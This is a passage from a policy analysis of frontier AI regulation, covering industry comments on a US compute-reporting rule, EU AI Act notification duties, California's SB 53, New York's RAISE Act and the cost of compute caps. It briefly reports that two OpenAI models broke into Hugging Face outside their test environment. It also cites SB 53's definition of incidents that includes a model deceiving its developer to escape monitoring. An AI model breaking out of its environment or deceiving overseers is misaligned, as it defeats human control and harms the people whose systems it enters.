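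The way a company counts operations can determine whether it reports a training run. The proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A company that counted them as one would put a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 6 × 10^25 and conclude that it didn't have to report it. CCIA also found the definition of training unclear, because it included any process by which a model learns from data, and asked for a list of activities that did not count as training.

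SIIA (2024) supported the aims of the executive order and made similar requests about timing and counting. BIS wanted companies to send their notices by email, but SIIA objected to emailing secrets about AI models and suggested a secure portal. It also wanted BIS to collect only what national defense required and to match its rules to those being developed in Europe. SIIA worried that quarterly reports would burden startups, but BIS estimated that only large companies would have to file them.

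SIIA came closest to discussing a limit when it commented on BIS's questions about safety. It wrote that BIS should ask whether a company had the right safeguards in place, "rather than focusing on the concept of a 'pause'" in development or deployment. It also wrote that outside evaluators are not usually in a position to decide whether a company should release a model.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted companies to report only once a year. After surveying its members, it said that BIS had underestimated the work, because a report would need input from engineers, safety testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand for compute. The Chamber misread 333 hours as the most that BIS expected of any company, when it is the lowest average consistent with the bureau's estimates. If only five companies had to report, they would average 1,000 hours each, because the bureau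 estimated 5,000 hours in total.

Annual reporting would have changed the workload, but it would also have left half the year uncovered if companies still reported only their plans for the next six months. A notice sent in April would cover nothing after October, so a company could plan a run in November, train the model over the winter, and tell the government the following April. Reporting twice a year would just about close that gap. MIRI (2024), which supported the rule, told BIS that anything less frequent would be insufficient. It also wanted companies to report unexpected large runs promptly, for example within a week, so that they could not start a risky run just after filing a report.

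The Center for Data Innovation was the only one of the four to reject the threshold itself. It agreed that the information would help the government understand the industry, but argued that compute is a poor measure of risk because a model trained with less may be more dangerous. It wanted reporting to depend on how well a model performs. But nobody knows exactly how a model will perform until it is trained, so a company can't use a performance test to decide whether to report a planned run. The Center also asked for adjustments for open-source projects, where it is often unclear who owns a model.

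None of the four asked BIS to withdraw the rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had gone further in April 2024, when it commented on a different proposal that would have made cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. It told the government to "revise or rescind" the executive order behind that proposal. BSA, a software association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, was milder about the same proposal, asking for an international framework for reporting advanced models and no criminal penalties. The Chamber may have objected more strongly to the verification proposal than to the BIS rule because verification would have affected cloud companies' ordinary sales.

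Comments from the AI developers themselves are hard to find, so their views have to be inferred from their associations' comments and other evidence. OpenAI had praised the executive order in its letter against SB 1047, less than three weeks before BIS published the proposal. SIIA reported that the members of the Frontier Model Forum had agreed since the January survey on principles for counting training compute, which suggests that they expected to report it.

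### What became of the order and the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other orders and memoranda, and required White House officials to review everything agencies had done under them.

BIS seems never to have finished the rule. It was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the order behind it was revoked two months later. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* for fiscal year 2025 does not list it among the Commerce Department's completed actions, either as a new rule or a canceled one.

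The timing of the election also makes the mild comments harder to interpret. Comments were due on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order. An association that expected a Republican victory had little reason to strongly oppose a rule that might soon disappear.

### The duty to notify the European Commission

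A reporting duty did take effect in the European Union. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the American figure. The developer can argue in its notice that the model does not pose systemic risk.

A European notice has larger consequences than an American report would have had, because the Act's safety duties come with it. A company might therefore dislike notifying the Commission even if it did not mind revealing its compute.

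In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), to help developers comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns only models with systemic risk. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

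Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, but no Chinese companies. OpenAI had opposed testing and incident reporting in California's SB 1047 a year before it signed the code. The two decisions are not directly comparable, because OpenAI could still hope to stop the California bill, whereas the AI Act was already law and the code was the easiest way to comply with it.

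Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". The Act still required Meta to notify the Commission of any model above the threshold. TechInformed explained that a company that did not sign had to show in some other way that it was meeting its obligations. Meta's refusal therefore shows that it opposed the code, but is little evidence of whether it objected to revealing its compute.

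xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach". It thus accepted the chapter that depends on the compute threshold and rejected the two that apply to general-purpose models of every size. But the Act's documentation duties, which the transparency chapter covers, include recording how much compute a developer used for training. xAI may have disliked that part, or it may have been thinking mainly of copyright.

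The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is more than a leading company's training run costs today.

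On August 24, the Commission's AI Office used its powers to send developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

An incident in 2026 showed how little a regulator can learn from a compute figure. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. A notice that a model had passed 10^25 FLOP would not have warned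 anyone of the break-in.

### Why a company might resist disclosure alone

Companies' associations gave secrecy and cost as their reasons for wanting less disclosure. Lawyers and supporters of reporting suggest a third possible reason, that reporting makes a cap easier to impose, but none of the three associations mentioned it to BIS.

Companies have strong reasons to keep their compute secret. Six months' notice of a training run would tell a rival roughly when to expect the next model and how large it would be. Even with an old compute figure, a rival could test the model and estimate how efficient its developer's methods are. A list of clusters and security measures would also interest thieves and foreign spies.

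The proposal partly addressed this by promising that BIS would keep the reports confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. That promise does not protect the reports from theft, so the associations' requests for a secure portal and strict limits on data were sensible, and they were easy to grant without weakening the rule.

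For companies of this size, the paperwork cost too little to justify much of a fight. The associations were probably right that BIS had underestimated the hours, since some of their members had presumably answered the January survey. But suppose the true burden was ten times the BIS estimate, or about 3,300 hours a year for each of 15 companies. At $200 an hour, each company would spend about $670,000 a year, or 0.13% of the cost of a $500 million training run.

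A later cap on compute could cost companies far more than reporting does, and a government cannot enforce a cap unless it knows who has large computing clusters, where they are and what they are running. The law firm Dorsey (2024) told its clients that the proposal would restrict nothing by itself but would collect information that "could lead to further regulation" of AI activity across borders.

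Some supporters of the rule wanted the information partly for this purpose. MIRI wrote that the information could be crucial for "being able to prevent or halt dangerous AI development". It asked BIS to collect each cluster's location, number and type of chips, power use and main customers, and to find out how quickly its operator could shut it down. It also expected that BIS might have to lower the thresholds as algorithms improved. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and asked for a registry of chips that would track large collections of hardware. A government with this information would have much of what it needs to police a treaty like the one MIRI later drafted.

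A small increase in the chance of a cap would matter more to a company than the cost of reporting. Under the earlier assumptions for a $500 million run, a cap at a tenth of the planned compute would cost the company about $770 million. If reporting raised the chance of such a cap by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected loss would be $770,000, slightly more than the generous estimate of the yearly cost of the paperwork. A company that took this possibility seriously would have had good reason to oppose the whole rule.

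The associations did not behave as if their members were very worried about a cap. If they had been, they would have had reason to oppose the collection of data on clusters, or to ask for a guarantee that BIS would use the reports only for defense planning. SIIA came close to asking for that guarantee when it requested that the data be limited to national defense, and its remark about pauses shows it had noticed that some of the questions might lead to restrictions. But it presented the request as a matter of security and workload.

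The companies may have kept quiet for tactical reasons, because a company that objects to telling the government what it is building seems to be hiding something. They may also have thought that federal reporting would make stricter rules less likely, by giving legislators a reason to wait for the results. OpenAI had just argued that frontier safety was a federal matter, and the industry would have found it awkward to reject the mildest federal rule on offer.

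## SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which kept a compute threshold and cut the duties

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which regulates the largest AI models, on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both used a threshold of 10^26 operations. But SB 1047 would have banned dangerous releases and exposed developers to large damages, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York then passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Companies should have fought the new laws about as hard as SB 1047 if they objected mainly to the threshold, and less hard if they objected mainly to the duties.

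### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as for the original run. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore cross the threshold.

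Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases such a model, covering basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Such incidents include a model killing or injuring someone after its developer loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers.

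A frontier developer has further duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.

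SB 53 largely lets developers write their own frameworks, including which abilities count as dangerous and what precautions to take. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish or report what it must, misleads the public, or ignores its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the cost of a $500 million training run. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have been up to $50 million for the same run, plus damages.

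### What lawmakers took out

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) amended SB 53 to require yearly outside audits starting in 2030 and to cover only companies with more than $100 million in revenue. By September 11, when the committee analyzed the bill again, lawmakers had removed the audits and made many other cuts "to address opposition concerns".

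| Provision | Summer 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | every year from 2030 | none |
| Who can change the definition of a covered developer | the Attorney General | the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Models covered | a covered developer's smaller models too | only models above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | $100 million | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
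| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | public | confidential summaries |
| Whistleblower protection | employees and contractors | safety employees |

Changing which models the law covered gave the compute threshold a larger role. In the summer version, 10^26 operations determined which companies the law covered, and those companies also had duties for their smaller models. In the enacted law, the threshold also determines which models are covered. Lawmakers made this change to satisfy opponents, which is hard to explain if the opponents' main complaint was the threshold.

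The higher revenue test helped only companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million that were training frontier models. It made no difference to the largest developers, whose revenue exceeds both figures, or to startups with hardly any revenue, which would have escaped the heavier duties under either test. At MIRI's price, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million, so a company in that revenue range would have spent at least a fifth of its yearly revenue on one run.

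The Attorney General's power was also narrower than it looks in the table. The July text let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" from 2027, but including companies with fewer resources or companies well behind the frontier would have required a new law. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that SB 1047 gave unlimited discretion, and the July text already gave less.

Lawmakers did make one definition stricter: a catastrophic risk had originally meant more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, not 50.

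### Who changed position

Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only qualified support, endorsed SB 53. In a letter quoted by the committee, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic still preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It wrote that it and other leading labs already did most of what the bill required, and that without a law, competition might tempt them to disclose less. Because Anthropic expected the law to add little to its own burden and to hold its rivals to the same standard, its support is weak evidence of how it would respond to a more burdensome rule.

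OpenAI, Meta and Google publicly opposed SB 1047, but none of them is on the committee's list of SB 53's supporters and opponents. Their absence suggests they objected less to SB 53, though they could still have lobbied privately or through trade associations. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

The trade associations split over how firmly to oppose SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and CCIA had opposed that bill even after the August amendments. This time they and TechNet, another technology association, opposed the bill "unless amended" and thanked Wiener for the improvements. The Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it outright.

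In their letter, the Chamber, CCIA and TechNet objected that the revenue test let small developers off too lightly, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model. They quoted Bommasani and colleagues, who had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. They did not object that the compute threshold of 10^26 was too low. In 2024, CCIA's coalition had made nearly the opposite complaint, that SB 1047 would reach far beyond the largest companies. The associations nevertheless described their new position as consistent with their earlier one.

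Their other objections were about duties. They thought quarterly summaries were too frequent and might leak, and they saw no need for special whistleblower rules. They also wanted the law to say that a developer was not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error," though that is the maximum and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations.

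The compute threshold explains Newsom's change of position least well. He had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. SB 53 largely ignores them too, and its opening section states that they may require a future law. He signed it anyway and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The bill followed much of the advice of experts he had appointed, and its duties were far lighter than SB 1047's.

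### New York's RAISE Act

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. The legislature passed it in June, after removing provisions for audits and employee protection. The June text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one. It barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

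Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers amend it. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amended act copies much of SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test.

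| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Minimum cost of a newly trained model | $100 million | none | $100 million | none |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | yes | no | yes | no |
| Outside audits | yes | no | no | no |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
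| Maximum penalty, first violation | 10% of compute cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The amended act is still stricter than California's law in some ways. Under the text from the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name its main owners, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can write rules to carry out the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. New York cut the duties but gave officials more discretion than California did, although the compute threshold is set in the statute.

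### The campaign against Alex Bores

In 2026, Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that a political group called Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Other groups, partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $10 million to support Bores.

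Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). But Lasher also sponsored the RAISE Act, and his name comes right after Bores's on the bill. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether voters wanted to regulate AI.

The spending casts doubt on the idea that lighter duties satisfied the industry. Hochul had signed the weaker version of the act almost three months before the primary, yet the campaign against its sponsor continued. The group spent more than seven times the maximum penalty for a first violation, so the cost of complying with the act can hardly explain the campaign. More likely, donors feared what Bores might do in Congress, or wanted to discourage other legislators, as Bores warned. Either motive would fit a fear of stricter laws later. However, Brockman's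 donations are not a statement of OpenAI's policy, and the AI companies and their investors were on both sides.

### Attempts to override state law

The industry also hoped for federal preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress in the summer of 2025. In July, Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described alongside the RAISE Act and a similar bill from a Michigan Republican. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) noted that President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI in December, little more than a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

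A company could want Congress to preempt state laws so that it has fewer duties, which would happen if Congress put nothing in their place. It could also want a single set of rules, which a national standard would provide even if it imposed just as many duties. OpenAI's 2024 complaint about a "patchwork of state laws" suggests the second reason, but its letter leaves open whether it would accept state laws that matched.

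On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the third state with a law like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found the three laws nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI endorsed this common framework as the basis for a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism". This is some evidence that OpenAI was willing to accept state laws if they agreed with one another, at least once states had begun to pass them.

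But Illinois also requires yearly outside audits, which California had dropped ten months earlier. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. If OpenAI's endorsement covers the audits, California's decision to drop them was probably not what made SB 53 acceptable.

None of the federal efforts had stopped the state laws by November 2026. SB 53 had been in force since January. New York opened registration on November 10, and large developers have to register by January 1, 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*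 (2026). The Illinois law also starts in 2027. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, accepted the basic approach, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Whether the threshold or the duties mattered more

Public opposition fell from SB 1047 to SB 53, even though the threshold stayed at 10^26 operations and became tighter in practice. SB 53 has no cost floor like the one that would have raised SB 1047's effective threshold as compute became cheaper. Training runs had also grown, so 10^26 operations was smaller relative to the largest ones. Companies that objected mainly to the threshold should have objected more to SB 53.

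It is harder to tell which of the other provisions had bothered them, because SB 53 dropped so many at once. OpenAI endorsed the shared framework even though New York let officials add requirements and Illinois brought back audits. The most likely causes of the opposition to SB 1047 are therefore its ban on dangerous releases and its large damages, which neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act contains. This fits the letters of 2024, most of which objected to liability.

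The comparison is imperfect because a year had passed between the bills. By September 2025 the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's opening section. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also signed the European code of practice, which required similar work. A duty to publish a framework would have added less work for them in 2025 than in 2024, so they might have fought even a bill identical to the 2024 one less.

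Another veto was also less likely, because Newsom's own experts had since recommended transparency rules. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned against state regulation, and a company that expected it to override SB 53 had little reason to spend money and lose goodwill fighting the bill in Sacramento.

Companies may also have accepted a light law to prevent a stricter one. Suppose SB 53 costs a company $1 million a year and a stricter law would cost it $50 million. If accepting SB 53 lowers the chance of the stricter law from 10% to 5%, the company saves an expected $2.5 million a year, more than SB 53 costs it. It would accept SB 53 even if it disliked everything in it, including the threshold.

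Such a bargain would not have protected companies for long. They now face audits in Illinois and may face stricter rules in New York. In September 2026, before the RAISE Act had taken effect, Hochul said that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but SB 53 left that duty out.

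## Data centers already built or contracted

A company that has bought years' worth of chips has a direct reason to resist a rule that would leave them idle. Neither SB 1047 nor the laws that followed it would have done that, since a developer could cross their thresholds and keep training. A cap on hardware could idle a great many chips, and companies have far more to lose from such a cap now than they did in 2024.

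### Spending and contracts in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally. That is 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Most of the money goes to data centers and the chips inside them, although about a third of Amazon's spending was outside its cloud division. All four expect to spend more this year than they expected in January.

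| Company | 2026 spending expected in January | Expected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down.

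The companies have also signed contracts for later years. Together with Oracle, which rents out data centers, the four have committed more than $3 trillion, according to *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, almost eight times as much as a year earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies like these. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's total includes about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Both totals include some contracts at their maximum value, which the labs may never reach. They also overlap with the spending in the table, because Microsoft builds data centers partly to fulfill its contract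 with OpenAI.

Anthropic's documents for its planned share sale list a higher total for its commitments, $900.9 billion, including leases and some obligations unrelated to compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and about half before the end of 2030. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

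### Why companies can't easily back out

AI labs have to order compute long before they know how much they will need. A data center takes 18 to 24 months to build, and a gigawatt of capacity costs roughly $50 billion, according to Lyall's *The AI reckoning*, an account of an interview with Dario Amodei. Amodei said that a lab that buys too little can't serve its customers, and one that buys too much may be unable to pay for it.

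Many contracts require the lab to pay for a minimum amount of compute even if it doesn't use it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts, including these three, as non-cancelable unless the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic can cancel parts of another $218 billion.

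OpenAI has made no comparable public filing, and the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are unknown. One of the smaller contracts, with the cloud company TensorWave, covers 457 megawatts for six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic has committed to minimum payments for computing power, but many of its customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A cap that reduced what Anthropic could sell would therefore lower its income without lowering those payments.

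Who would lose money depends on what a limit forbids. Anthropic pays for capacity only as its suppliers deliver it, so if a law stopped Google from finishing a data center, Anthropic would probably owe nothing for that capacity, and Google would bear the cost of the half-built site. If the law let Google finish it but restricted how Anthropic could use the chips, Anthropic would probably still owe the minimum payment.

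Companies increasingly borrow to build data centers, so lenders share the risk. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Some of Microsoft's rivals have raised more money from investors because of high infrastructure costs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears*, 2026). In November, Oracle said it had all the funding it needed for its OpenAI contract after raising $20 billion (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026). Its funding plan combined new shares, bonds and credit from suppliers (EconoTimes, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*, 2026).

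Some of this debt is expensive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes $42 billion of notes that cover rent on Anthropic's chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of coming due in cash, so a debt of $1 billion would grow to about $1.54 billion in five years.

Chips also lose value quickly, so even a temporary cap would cause permanent losses. Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest on data centers, which last seven to 40 years. A two-year pause would use up a third of the equipment's expected life, or about $22 billion of equipment for every $100 billion Alphabet had just invested. The loss could be larger if the chips become outdated sooner. Amodei warned that faster and cheaper chips arrive within a year and that some companies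 may be too optimistic about how long the old ones will stay useful.

### When past spending is a good reason to resist

A data center is expensive to build and cheap to run, and a cap on computing power can destroy its future income. It is rational for a company to defend that income. Defending the project because of the money already spent on it would be the sunk cost fallacy, since the company can't get that money back whatever it decides.

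Suppose a company spends $50 billion on a gigawatt of capacity and demand is disappointing. The data center brings in $6 billion a year, costs $2 billion a year to run, and will last five more years. The company will earn only $20 billion after running costs, so it should never have built the data center, but it should still run it. A cap that closed the site would cost the company that $20 billion, ignoring interest. The company would be committing the sunk cost fallacy if it claimed a $50 billion loss, because the other $30 billion is gone with or without the cap.

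Contracts with minimum payments have a similar effect before the money is spent. When returns are falling, a cap slightly below a company's plan normally costs it little, because the company saves nearly as much on compute as it loses by having less of it. A company that has to pay for the compute anyway saves nothing, so it bears the whole loss.

The same power law as before, with an exponent of a = 0.05, shows how much this matters. If a cap allows 1/k of the planned compute, and the company recovers a share s of the price of the compute it can't use for training, its loss as a share of the training budget is

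(k^a − 1)/a − s(1 − 1/k)

The value of s is 1 if the company never buys the compute, and 0 if it has to pay for it but leaves it idle. The table shows the losses on a planned $500 million training run.

| Cap on the run | Company never buys the compute (s = 1) | Reuses it at 80% of its price (s = 0.8) | Pays and leaves it idle (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% below the plan | $3 million | $13 million | $53 million |
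| Half the plan | $103 million | $153 million | $353 million |
| A tenth of the plan | $770 million | $860 million | $1.22 billion |

A cap 10% below the plan costs a company almost 19 times as much if it has to pay for the compute it can't use. A company can therefore have good reason to fight even a cap slightly below its plan while its returns are falling, if it has already committed to the compute and has no other use for it.

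### What a cap on research would cost

Companies usually do have another use for their chips. The loss from a cap on capabilities research, the work that makes AI models more capable, is roughly

loss = V × c × d × (1 − u)

V is the value of the fleet's future income after running costs, which may be more or less than the company paid for the chips. c is the share of the fleet that does capabilities research, and d is the share of that research the cap displaces. The next-best use of the displaced chips earns u times as much as the research did.

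A company might own chips worth $100 billion and use them for capabilities research 60% of the time. A cap that displaces a third of that research would affect $20 billion worth of chips. If the next-best use of those chips earns 80% as much, the company loses $4 billion. If they have no other use, it loses all $20 billion.

The formula treats every hour of research as equally valuable, which falling returns make unlikely. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in AI software as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so losing a third of the research compute slows progress by only 17%. If the value of research is proportional to progress, the displaced work was worth about $10 billion, not $20 billion. Falling returns would then halve the loss from an idle fleet, but the remaining loss would still be large enough to give companies a reason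 to resist limits.

Under the same model, labs also have a growing reason to keep their research compute. If AI doubled the amount of useful research labor, each unit of compute would contribute about 1.46 times as much to progress. In the simpler example, the displaced research would be worth about $29 billion instead of $20 billion. If other uses still earned $16 billion, the loss would rise from $4 billion to $13 billion.

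### How labs divide their compute

A 60% share for capabilities research is realistic for Anthropic. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Kahn puts research computing and infrastructure alone at $9.7 billion, which is more than Downing's total. Kahn's number probably includes other research costs, because Sacra's figures also imply a total of $8.9 billion. Kahn's figure for serving customers is $2.4 billion, about 27% of the $8.9 billion, which would leave roughly 70% for research.

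Some of that research is on safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how the company allocates its compute. Safety work took about 6% of its research compute from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research takes 70% of all compute, safety takes about 4%, leaving at most 66% for capabilities. That week may not be typical, and Anthropic said it would expect its figures to change if labs coordinated a slowdown.

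The other assumption, that displaced chips would earn 80% as much elsewhere, is harder to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that labs publish audited figures on how they use compute and then move much of it away from capabilities research. The paper illustrates the change with made-up percentages for one lab.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
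| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The rest is compute for serving customers whose results the lab also uses for training, which Larsen and Dean count toward capabilities.

For a fleet worth $100 billion, this change would reassign chips worth about $45 billion. Chips worth $32 billion would go to customers. If those chips earned 80% of what they did before, the lab would lose $6.4 billion on them. The other $13 billion would go mainly to safeguards and safety research, which bring in little money directly. The lab would lose about $19 billion in total, far more than in the simple example but less than half of what it would lose if the chips stood idle.

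Some evidence suggests that labs could find paying work for displaced chips. Anthropic uses the same compute for developing models, internal work and serving customers, according to Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview. Anthropic also bought $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra, so at least one large buyer was short of capacity. The five leading labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so many other companies could rent what the labs gave up.

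But 80% looks optimistic for a change as large as Larsen and Dean's, because the lab would have to sell 2.7 times as much computing to its customers. If customers buy 2% more for each 1% cut in price, the lab would have to cut its prices by about 39%, and its revenue from customers would rise by only 64%. Each extra chip would earn about 40% as much as the chips already serving customers, and the lab would lose about $32 billion instead of $19 billion. If every lab moved chips to serving customers at the same time, prices would fall further. A lab that already turns customers away for lack of compute would do better than these estimates.

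### Hardware caps and caps on training runs

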